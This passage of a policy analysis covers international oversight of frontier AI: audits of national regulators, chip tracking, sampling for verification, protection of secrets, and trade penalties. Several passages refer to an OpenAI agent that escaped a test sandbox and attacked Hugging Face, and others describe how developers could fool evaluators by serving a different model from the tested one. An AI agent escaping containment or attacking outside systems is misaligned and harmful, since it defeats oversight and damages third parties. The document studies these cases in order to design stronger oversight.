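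All member governments receive the final report and the audited state's plan for corrections. The public sees them only if the state gave permission before the audit. This is a good rule because it stops a state from waiting for a good result before it agrees to publish. The new rules also provide for a public graphic showing how far each state has implemented the audit standard.

The IMO also publishes lessons from its audits without naming the states concerned. According to IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)*, an analysis of the first summary identified five main areas of recurring problems, and a fuller analysis covers 68 audits from 2016 to 2019. A new AI body could do the same after its first few audits, but with so few frontier states, readers would probably guess which states were involved.

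The IMO reports that it has audited 168 states, or 94 per cent of its members, since audits became mandatory in 2016. This shows that nearly every government will accept an audit of its regulators if the terms are mild enough. In the next round, which begins in July 2027, the IMO will use data that states supply between audits to decide which of them to visit first. An AI regime should not, however, copy the audited state's veto over the audit team. China and the United States would each have reasons to refuse the other's experts, and if each could also refuse any other auditor it found too strict, the audit would lose much of its independence. The regime could instead let each state reject a limited number of auditors on security grounds.

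### How FATF separates laws from results

FATF grades each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance means having the laws and institutions that FATF's 40 recommendations call for, and the country gets a grade from "compliant" to "non-compliant" on each recommendation. FATF grades effectiveness from "high" to "low" on each of 11 results that the system should achieve, which it calls "immediate outcomes". One outcome is that the authorities investigate money laundering and that courts convict and punish offenders. A country with an excellent money-laundering law can still get a low grade for this outcome if its prosecutors never use the law.

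The assessors are mostly officials from other countries, with experience in law, financial supervision or policing. They study the country's laws, visit it to interview officials and banks, and write a report. FATF's members then debate, adopt and publish the report. The current round of evaluations follows a six-year cycle. In a 2022 review of its results, FATF found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively. ICAO's figures show the same pattern.

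Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to assess outcomes in a similar way. For example, it could check whether the regulator finds badly isolated test sites before an AI agent escapes from them, and whether companies repair faults by the regulator's deadline.

Auditing states is difficult for frontier AI because there are few cases to examine. A country with a large banking system may have thousands of suspicious payments and many prosecutions, so assessors can look for patterns. A country with three frontier developers may impose no penalties in a year, either because all three obeyed the rules or because the regulator never checked. Auditors would have to study individual cases to find out which.

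### Can a state pass while a company breaks the rules?

The main objection to auditing states is that a regulator that looks good on paper may be supervising a company that breaks the rules. Suppose the United States had had an AI regulator in July 2026 and the IAIO had audited it that month. The auditors could have been satisfied with its sound laws, trained inspectors and inspection reports while OpenAI's agent was attacking Hugging Face.

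Sampling company files is a partial answer. The auditors would pick a developer and follow its case through the regulator's records, from the licence application to the inspector's visit, the faults found and the evidence that the company fixed them. The auditors would have to choose the files themselves, since a regulator would naturally offer its best ones. ICAO has been training its auditors in a related skill. More than 110 of them took a safety management course that covered how to tell whether people use a process or only have it on paper (described in the same ICAO newsletter).

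A simple calculation shows how many files they might need. Suppose a regulator holds 200 inspection files, and in ten of them nobody followed up a serious fault. If auditors draw n files at random, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is

1 − C(190, n) / C(200, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 files the chance is about 66 per cent, and with 60 files it is about 97 per cent. Frontier AI makes this easier than aviation does, because a country has so few frontier developers that auditors could examine files on every one.

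However, a file only contains what the regulator knows. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the attack, so no regulator's file would have mentioned it before then. If the inspector never tested the sandbox, the report won't reveal a hole in it. Auditors could also accompany a national inspector to a site chosen at short notice and watch the inspector try to reach an outside server from a test machine. They would learn about both the inspector and the site, while the national regulator kept its legal authority over the company.

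Even direct inspection would miss many violations. An international inspector who visited OpenAI in June would not have seen an escape in July. A state audit may do better on some questions. An auditor could have asked whether the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives also had a protected way to tell the regulator, and whether the regulator would have acted on the warning. The objection is a good reason to require file sampling and joint visits, but a much weaker reason to replace state audits with international inspectors.

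### Sending inspectors to the company

A single team of international inspectors could apply the same test in California, London and Beijing, whereas national regulators may interpret the same rule differently. Other states might also trust international inspectors more. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, observing that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible.

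International inspectors of AI firms would need to be as skilled as the people they inspect, and a regime would have to pay for them in addition to the national regulators that leading AI states are likely to want anyway. Governments would also be reluctant to let foreign officials into their most valuable companies, mainly because those officials might learn secrets. Trager and colleagues leave oversight of the most advanced firms to their home states for this reason.

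They make an exception for states that want help. A country that hosts a developer or a large data centre but has no one able to supervise it could ask the IAIO to monitor the company directly. IAIO staff would do the technical work, and the country would impose any penalties. It would not have to pay to build a technical agency and retrain its staff whenever the standards changed. It might also join the regime sooner, because it would not have to set up its own regulator first.

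Trager and colleagues add that the IAIO might find it cheaper to certify states that use this service. That is a little worrying, because the IAIO would be judging a system in which its own staff had done most of the inspecting. A team of regulators from other countries should probably do that part of the audit.

Aviation has a similar arrangement at regional level. Some small states rely on regional organisations for part of their safety oversight, and ICAO now offers to assess those organisations for a fee. In October 2024 it completed the first assessment under the revised programme, for an East African Community agency. ICAO warns that a state which delegates oversight is still responsible for it, and still needs enough staff to deal with the organisation and use its information. The same would be true of states that used the IAIO's service. If the IAIO reported that a developer's sandbox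 was unsafe, someone in the home state would have to understand the report and have the power to stop the test.

Other countries could also pressure a state into accepting this monitoring by making it a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues think this would be controversial and could make IAIO certification less valuable.

### Tracing products and reviewing testers

Forestry regulators cannot tell by looking at a plank whether it came from a responsibly managed forest, and neither method solves this problem. The Forest Stewardship Council therefore certifies the whole chain of custody. Wood keeps its certified status only if every business that handles it on the way to the shop is also certified, and auditors check the records at each stage.

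A tracing system for AI could support the IAIO's ban on imports that contain AI from uncertified states. A company that sold accounting software, for example, would record which model the software used, who trained it and where. A digital fingerprint could confirm that a model file was identical to the certified one, but even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the company would need a new record for each version. It could also evade the check by running an uncertified model on its own servers and giving customers only the answers. Tracing shows where a model came from but not whether its developer tested it safely, so it could only supplement the audits.

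Peer review among testing bodies, the IEC's method, would be useful for AI institutes. British and American evaluators, for example, could each repeat a sample of the other's tests. The reviewers would understand the tests better than a general auditor would, but they might go easy on each other because each would soon need the other's approval. The institutes' present network doesn't include China, so its members would be vouching only for one another.

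The table compares these methods as they might work for frontier AI.

| Method | Cost | Sovereignty | Consistency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the state | Low; a small central staff | State keeps control of its companies | Varies with national regulators | Fair; governments lend many of the auditors |
| Audit of the state, with sampled files and joint visits | Moderate | Foreign auditors see some company records | Better; auditors compare real cases | Better, if auditors choose the cases |
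| International inspection of firms | High | Foreign inspectors enter companies | High | High, if no single state controls the budget |
| Tracing through certified businesses | Mostly falls on companies | Little intrusion on states | Varies among certifiers | Weaker; companies usually pay the certifier |
| Peer review among testers | Low | Testing stays national | Improves as testers compare methods | Weaker; reviewers depend on each other |

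An audit with sampled files and joint visits seems the best choice for states with frontier developers and a working regulator. It would have caught a regulator that ignored its own inspectors, and would cost much less than a permanent international inspectorate. In states without a working regulator, direct monitoring by the IAIO is better because there is little to audit.

Either way, the regime needs a reliable budget and some protection against delay. ICAO acknowledges that its audit programmes have come to depend more on voluntary funding and borrowed staff. In 2022–2024, states asked to postpone about 30 per cent of its aviation security audits, often so late that ICAO could not arrange another audit in time. An IAIO certificate could lapse on its expiry date if a state put off the next visit without good reason.

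### What an audit could build on in 2026

A state can be audited only if it has a regulator with legal powers and records to examine. The European Union comes closest to having one. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. EU member states also let officials from a body above them check companies directly, but they share a parliament and a court, which the IAIO's members would not.

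In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states, chiefly California's SB 53 and, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act. An auditor could compare the safety framework a company publishes under SB 53 with any findings state officials had made about its practices. Illinois SB 315 concerns audits of frontier developers, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. An international team could use a registry to identify the companies' auditors, then ask who pays them and whether the state has ever removed one for poor work.

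The federal arrangement is much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company. These are sensible measures, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The IAIO could not reasonably give a state credit for a promise that the state's regulator cannot enforce.

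Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let evaluators from outside organisations work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators who are there every day could notice an escaped agent much sooner than an auditor who visits once a year. But this promise is voluntary too, and a company could end the arrangement when the evaluators became inconvenient. A law could prevent that by giving them a fixed term and requiring them to send serious findings to the regulator. If they reported only to the company, the regulator would have no record of their work for an international auditor to sample.

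## Checking what developers do without spreading their secrets

Suppose a developer tells its national regulator that it trained one large model on 5,000 chips and tested it for dangerous skills before release. To check this, the regulator would need to know where the developer's chips are, whether the developer also used them for a second training run, and whether it tested the same model it released. International auditors would want enough of this evidence to trust the regulator's conclusion, but the evidence often contains the secrets the developer most wants to protect.

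*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), distinguishes between checking that a declaration is true and checking that it is complete. They point out that a cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a determined cheat would build a hidden data centre.

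The methods are at very different stages of development. The ratings below come mostly from Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assessed 20 hardware-based mechanisms. The ratings for network recordings and staff evidence follow Baker and colleagues.

| Question | Evidence | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Chip register | Who should have each chip, and where | Needs engineering but no basic research |
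| | Timed replies from chips | A chip's rough location | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| | Satellite images | That a large data centre exists | Ready for large sites |
| Did a large training run take place? | Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Ready |
| | Electricity use | That many chips were busy | Ready as a rough guide |
| | Network recordings | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Needs research |
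| | Repeating part of the training | Whether the declared run produced the model | Needs research |
| | Tamper-resistant counters in chips | How much calculation the chips did | Needs research, then years to spread |
| Did the developer test the released model? | Access to the model and a digital fingerprint | Which file the evaluator tested | Ready for files, but not for confirming what servers run |
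| All three | Site inspections | What equipment and records are on site | Ready |
| | Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know and will admit | Ready, but reliability unknown |

### Finding the chips

The IAIO could keep the chip register that Trager and colleagues recommend and follow each new chip from the factory onwards, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. This is feasible because so few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them.

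Chips already in use are harder to register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement from MIRI researchers, would have officials collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server companies. Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites. They might also visit every aluminium smelter, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre.

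Public information already shows a lot about who owns chips but much less about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those, or 10,000 chips, could perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold, in about a month at the speed assumed earlier.

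A monitor can also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if a server in London receives the answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The test can show that a chip is not in Beijing, but it cannot show which building in London the chip is in. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the connection may be slow.

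Satellites can help find undeclared data centres if they are large enough. A data centre with 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images but missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their detection limit of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also cannot rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be deliberately hidden.

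Satellites would therefore probably miss a site just above the example licence threshold of 1,000 chips, so a regulator would have to rely on the register, sales records and insiders. Monitoring declared sites is useful even if others are hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer with a small secret data centre would still want to use large monitored clusters, because they are major sources of computing power.

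### Recognising a training run

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing. Electricity records help a little because a large training run uses a lot of power for weeks, but climate simulations and cryptocurrency mines can do the same. Software that combines power use with other signals has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who try to disguise their work.

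A better approach is to add up all the operations the chips could have performed and ask the developer to account for them. At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 chips running for 90 days could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer declares a run of 10²⁵, it still has to explain the remaining 6 × 10²⁴. Some chips may have been idle or serving customers, but the remainder is also about as much computing as Kimi K2.5 took to train. The method is not very precise, and an error of 10 per cent in the total could hide a run above Trager and colleagues' example threshold of 10²⁴.

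The monitor could confirm the declared run by repeating part of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used between them. The monitor would choose one interval, repeat that part of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. A match would be good evidence that the record is genuine, but researchers still have to make sure that a developer can't fake it.

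A device on the cables between chips could record the data they exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version of this to provide raw evidence of how a cluster uses its computing power. The same kind of record could show whether an agent in a supposedly air-gapped test had contacted an outside server, but it cannot reveal an undeclared cluster. Ansari argues that such a device should meet the IAEA's standard, under which equipment must show inspectors if someone has tampered with it but need not be impossible to break into.

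Counters built into the chips might be the most direct check. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and an operator may be able to alter the readings. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years for enough chips to include them. Devices outside the chips could arrive sooner. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, say that focused work might take as little as several months. That seems optimistic, because Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in analysing what these devices record. Harack, Trager and colleagues also judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

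Until then, monitors would depend heavily on inspectors and insiders. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term, because physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could read the operator's logs, watch staff start a job, and interview them separately to compare their accounts. A secret training run might involve many engineers, any of whom could report it. But Baker and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work, since it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A government that frightens its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower scheme, so a monitor should not treat the two as independent checks.

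Greater access also exposes more secrets. An inspector who reads the logs of a training run may learn how the developer trained its model. Companies therefore often have the most reason to resist the methods that are ready now.

### Matching the tests to the released model

A digital fingerprint can show that the tested file matches the one the developer calls its released version, but the developer's servers may still use another file to answer customers. A company could test a cautious version and then sell access to a more capable one.

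An evaluator could send questions to the public service and compare the answers with those of the approved model. But a dishonest developer might recognise the evaluator from the questions or the internet address, and use the approved model only for those answers. The same model can also answer a question slightly differently each time, so the evaluator has to allow for some variation, and a lightly modified model might go undetected.

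Confidential computing, a feature of some chips, could eventually provide better evidence. It seals data off even from the machine's owner and can certify which program is running, so in principle a server could use it to prove that it was running the tested model. Ansari considers it suitable at present for limited checks on single chips, but not for whole training runs, which use thousands of chips.

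None of this would reveal a model the company uses only internally. The agent that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not announced, so checks on OpenAI's public products would have missed that model. Developers would have to declare internal models too, and inspectors could compare their lists with the models staff say they use.

### How many checks are enough

Monitors cannot examine everything. A nuclear inspector in a storeroom with a thousand sealed containers, for example, might not have time to open every one. Baker and colleagues note that past verification schemes have often relied on random samples, which may miss small violations.

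Suppose that r of N items are false and the inspector checks n at random. Each false item has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping, so the chance that they all escape is roughly (1 − n/N)ʳ. If the inspector is willing to accept a chance β of missing all of them, the number of checks needed is

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r)).

Suppose an inspector has 1,000 items to check and accepts a 5 per cent chance of missing every false one. The inspector needs about 259 checks if ten items are false, 776 if two are false, and 950, almost all of them, if only one is false.

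For AI, how much work sampling saves depends on whether the monitor samples training projects or chips. If it samples projects, and one forbidden project could cause a disaster, r is 1 and sampling saves very little. Sampling chips works better because a large project uses thousands of them. If a developer secretly uses 10,000 of its million chips for a forbidden run, and checking any one of those chips would reveal it, about 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the run. A monitor should therefore sample chips or their records wherever possible, and check every project. Inspecting a chip today may reveal little about what it did last month, which is another reason to develop secure records for individual chips.

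Repeated visits help too, if the violation lasts. If one item in 1,000 is false, a sample of 259 has about a 26 per cent chance of including it. Ten separate samples of that size raise the chance to 95 per cent, but a three-month training run would end long before the tenth monthly visit. Sampling also requires a complete list, because checking declared chips, however many, won't reveal a hidden data centre.

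### How oversight leaks secrets

The most obvious danger is theft of the model, since each evaluator who holds a copy of the weights is another target for thieves. Trager and colleagues also worry about what staff learn on the job. A few details about an algorithm, the preparation of training data or the settings of a training run might save a rival months of work, and an employee can remember them without copying a file. Regulators would also store documents that hackers could steal.

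Even a published standard can hint at a developer's discovery. Trager and colleagues give the example of one that makes training ten times more efficient. The IAIO might need to know about it to set the right compute threshold, but telling the IAIO could also inform competitors and hostile governments. A sudden tenfold cut in the threshold would suggest that someone had made a major advance. Regulators can reduce this risk by sharing how much compute a model used and how well it scored, but not the method. In some cases, only the home state's regulator may need to know until the discovery starts to spread.

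Test methods also need protection, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass, and questions about making a pathogen may themselves be dangerous. But not all tests need this protection. Trager and colleagues think an international body could set standards for detecting bias, or for checking whether a model gives instructions for terrorism, without knowing much about companies' secrets.

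### Protecting secrets and what it costs

The IAIO plan relies mainly on national regulators, which would act as a "firewall" between companies and the international body. This is probably the best starting point because companies already have to obey their home state. But other countries would have to trust a regulator that may want to protect a national champion. The regulator would also hold several companies' secrets in one place, which foreign spies would try hard to get into.

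The IAEA offers a precedent for protecting the information that the international body does need. After the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq following the 1991 Gulf War, the agency began to consider intelligence from national governments while keeping its own ability to check it. Staff signed confidentiality agreements, and only a few could see the material. The agency also punished breaches and improved its security. Governments could brief the director general and a few chosen staff privately. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), which Trager and colleagues cite, that these protections led governments to share more.

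The same arrangement might work less well for AI. A government that gives the IAEA intelligence usually exposes another country's programme, whereas here the United States would be disclosing its own companies' methods. Trager and colleagues expect leading states to refuse in some cases. Restricted briefings also require everyone else to accept conclusions without seeing the evidence. Powerful states make sure they trust the IAEA's director general before the appointment, but smaller ones may not share that confidence.

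Privacy-preserving checks would avoid some of this by letting a computer examine the secrets and report only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the check has four steps:

- Equipment in the developer's data centre produces a short code for each model, program and set of data. The code doesn't reveal the original but allows anyone who later has the original to confirm that it matches.
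- The developer sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and secure.
- The foreign government sends its secret tests there.
- The neutral data centre confirms that the originals match their codes, runs the tests and releases only the results.

Britain could then test an American model's knowledge of pathogens without receiving the model or revealing its questions to the developer. This is the most attractive remedy in the long run, but it needs expensive new infrastructure and more research. The neutral data centre would be a very valuable target. Neither side can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it, and Ansari describes how researchers repeatedly broke the protections of SGX, an earlier Intel system for sealing off data. A dishonest government could also write a "test" whose results secretly included details of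 the model. Someone would have to confirm that the test does what its author claims, ideally without learning the questions.

A simpler option is to accept a state's recommended standard without its reasons. The United States might tell the IAIO that models with certain features need an extra security test but refuse to say which discovery made it necessary. This can work quickly and reveals almost nothing secret. However, Trager and colleagues expect an unexplained recommendation to be less persuasive. Other experts couldn't improve it, and a government might propose a rule mainly because it would hurt a foreign competitor. Such standards could expire after a year unless the state gives enough evidence to renew them. A state that doesn't want to share its reasons could also run the test on foreign models itself, much as the United States runs its own checks in aviation.

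### When a home state keeps evaluators out

A home state can control foreign evaluators' access to models, as the US did when it blocked early access for Britain's AI Security Institute until October 2026. Bloomberg reported in September that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 (LBC, *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Bloomberg also reported that the company gave the institute no explanation for withholding its latest Mythos model.

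The block ended after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. Accounts differ on how formal the measure was. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, describes it as a request. If it was only a request, the case is more worrying, because it suggests that a home state can cut off foreign evaluators without passing a law or giving them anything to appeal against.

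Checking a model's security before sharing it abroad is reasonable in itself, since every additional evaluator is another possible source of leaks. But Britain is a close ally with the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating powerful models. If its evaluators can lose access, those from a country that Washington trusts less would be in a much weaker position. Britain's restored access may not last. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that the institute could test the latest models.

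An international regime could make access a condition of certification. The home state would have to admit approved evaluators within a fixed time or give a security reason for refusing. If it refused, the evaluators could work on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the model, or send their tests to the home state's institute to run. Sending the tests would reveal the questions to that institute, so the evaluators would need to hold some back. Britain had no right of access in September and had to rely on persuasion.

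## Trade penalties and shared benefits as reasons to comply

A right of access for foreign evaluators would be more effective if a home state lost something by refusing them. Under the IAIO plan, the state could lose its certificate and, with it, some of its trade. Whether that would persuade it to comply depends on how much the trade is worth and how much the state gains by breaking the rules.

### How conditional market access works

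Suppose a member state lets a favoured developer skip its safety tests, and the IAIO withdraws the state's certificate. The other members can act without waiting for the UN Security Council, because each already has a law that admits AI products only if the models in their supply chain come from certified states. A German company could no longer sell accounting software that runs on the developer's model. Trager and colleagues would apply the rule to any AI involved in developing a product, so a foreign carmaker that had used the model to design its brakes could also lose its German customers, even if the finished car contained no AI.

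Members can also stop exporting advanced chips, models and other AI products to the uncertified state. They could borrow useful practices from existing export control groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members of these groups tell one another which exports look sensitive, and a "no undercut" policy prevents a buyer refused by one member from buying from another.

An import ban mainly hurts a state whose companies sell AI abroad. A state without an AI industry would lose little from one, but it may depend heavily on foreign chips and models, so an export ban would hurt it more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced AI chips. The proposal builds on the American export controls of October 2022, which rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan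 and South Korea.

Both restrictions have gaps. Software is harder to stop at a border than a machine. An import ban also puts little pressure on a developer that gives its models away, although members could still stop companies from selling products built on them.

A more basic problem with the export restriction is that it may still apply to states that comply. Trager and colleagues expect that states will need certification to buy sensitive technology but that certification won't guarantee a sale, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. Even if China passed every IAIO audit, the United States could still refuse to sell it the best chips. A penalty gives a state no reason to comply if the state suffers it either way. To use chips as an incentive, governments would have to promise any certified state at least some chips that it could not otherwise buy.

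The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with mostly Chinese contributors, argues that export controls have not effectively limited the spread of AI and have made countries less willing to cooperate on safety. One of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-wrote the IAIO proposal. This criticism targets countries that use controls to gain a strategic advantage. A restriction that ended on certification would be easier to defend, if governments did lift it.

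### When complying pays

A simple condition shows how penalties and benefits work together. Let g be what a state gains by breaking the rules, for example by letting its developer reach the market before a foreign rival. The state keeps this gain even if others find out. Let p be the chance that they do find out, S the trade penalty that follows, and B the value of the membership benefits that the state then loses. It expects to lose p(S + B), so complying pays if

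p(S + B) ≥ g.

Suppose g is $10 billion and p is 0.3. Without membership benefits, the penalty has to be at least $10 billion/0.3, or about $33 billion. If the state would also lose benefits worth $15 billion, a penalty of about $18 billion is enough. The table shows how much the required penalty depends on the probability of detection.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed without benefits | Penalty needed if B = 15 |
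|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0 |

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows g for a real state. They also hold only if members punish every violation they detect. If members detect 30 per cent of violations but punish only half of those, the chance of punishment is 0.15, and the state must stand to lose about 67 in total.

The condition does not include the harm to other countries. Suppose one state lets a developer release a model that helps fraudsters steal $1 billion abroad, and another lets a developer release a model that helps someone cause an epidemic costing $1 trillion. If each state gains 10 and runs the same risk of detection, the same penalty deters both. The epidemic would also hurt the home state, which reduces its gain, but the state has no selfish reason to count the harm to other countries. In practice,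 the more harmful violation may be harder to deter, because the most dangerous models are probably also among the most valuable, and a state would have more reason to hide one.

Members could impose larger penalties for more dangerous violations, but only up to the value of the trade they can cut off. They should also concentrate their monitoring on the most dangerous projects, since a higher chance of detection makes up for a limited penalty.

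### When a state hopes to win a race

Trade penalties work best when breaking a rule brings an ordinary commercial advantage, and are weaker if a state expects a violation to give it a decisive lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines agreements that rely partly on restrictions built into chips. In its simple model, stability depends on how much defecting first improves a state's chance of winning the race. A state that had secretly learned how to disable the restrictions on its own chips could pull ahead while its rivals were still learning to do the same.

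A state with a large enough lead in AI might also need less from other states. Trade penalties and the loss of shared benefits would then hurt it less, just as it stood to gain more from breaking the rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls it uncertain whether states with and without advanced AI will continue to gain from trading with each other.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful. It treats the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the others do. On this view g is negative, and states mainly need assurance that their rivals are holding back too. The paper concludes that states would probably not need enforcement. It contrasts this conclusion with a 2023 article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue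 data centre by airstrike.

A trust dilemma is plausible if both governments believe that a project could kill their own populations. It is much less plausible for a skipped test on a commercial model, because the developer's home state gets the revenue while people elsewhere bear much of the risk. Designers of a civilian regime should therefore assume that breaking its rules will sometimes be profitable.

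### Making enforcement a condition of the certificate

Cutting off trade also costs the countries that do it. Each member would prefer that the others punish a violation while its own companies keep buying the violator's cheap model. Suppose enforcing the ban costs a member 2, and its own share of the added safety is worth 1. That member does best by leaving enforcement to others, and if every member reasons this way, nobody punishes the violator.

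Under the stronger version of the IAIO plan, a state must write the import and export restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. A member that kept trading with the violator could lose access to the other members' markets, worth perhaps 20, so it would be better off spending 2 on enforcement. Because the restrictions apply by default, a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to use political capital to change the rules. Trager and colleagues point out that this largely reverses the usual problem, because states now need to act together to avoid enforcement.

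This version is harder to launch. A parliament might accept safety tests at home but refuse to promise in advance that it will block goods from a major trading partner. Trager and colleagues agree that the founders would need more political will, but add that leaders could honestly present the agreement to voters as a serious attempt to solve the problem.

The exit of one large market could also unravel the agreement. Suppose a small member's trade in AI products with the rest of the group is worth 100, of which 60 is with one large market. If the large market leaves, the small member can stay certified and keep trade worth 40, or leave too and keep the 60. Each departure makes staying less attractive for the remaining members. Trager and colleagues warn that such a cascade could reduce the agreement to its weaker version or end it. Under the weaker version, the small member could keep its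 certificate and trade with both sides.

States could begin with the weaker version and make enforcement compulsory later. A sensible time to switch would be when the group is large enough that, if any one member left, the others would still trade more with each other than with that member.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

No world government can force a state to join a regime or stay in it. Barrett (1994) starts from this fact in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that states join and keep the rules because it is in their interest. The economic literature reviewed in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) uses two tests: internal stability, which means that no member would gain by leaving, and external stability, which means that no outsider would gain by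 joining.

Members can try to hold an agreement together by threatening to abandon it if anyone leaves, but they have to be willing to carry out the threat. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies this using a prisoners' dilemma, in which all states are better off if everyone cooperates but each does best by free riding.

Suppose that each state that cooperates gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. With 11 states, each gets 11 − 10 = 1 if all cooperate. If one leaves, the other ten get 10 − 10 = 0 by continuing, so they lose nothing by stopping too. Their threat to stop is therefore credible, and it keeps every state in. With 200 states, each gets 190 if all cooperate. If one leaves, the others still get 189 each by continuing, and they will not give that up to punish a single free rider.

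For 200 states to sustain full cooperation in this example, the cost to each would have to be at least 199, which leaves a gain of at most 1. Barrett concludes that agreements among nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small. If safety rules could prevent an AI catastrophe, the gains would be large, and members would be very unlikely to stop testing their own models because one state had refused to join. Trade penalties avoid this problem because members can punish the free rider while keeping the rules. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol has such penalties, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change does not.

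He also finds that an agreement that can deter states from leaving can easily deter them from cheating, because a member can't harm the others more by cheating than by leaving. This result is less reassuring for AI because it assumes that members notice the cheating, and a state might hide a training run even though it could not leave the IAIO in secret.

### The climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested trade penalties in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Each region decides whether to join a club whose members price carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent, and for each combination looked for a set of members that no group of regions would want to change.

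Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

He illustrates how the tariff changes the decision with an example of the United States, which assumes that the carbon price is $25 and that all the other high-income countries have joined.

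| Tariff on non-members | Net benefit if the US joins | Net benefit if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4 per cent | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

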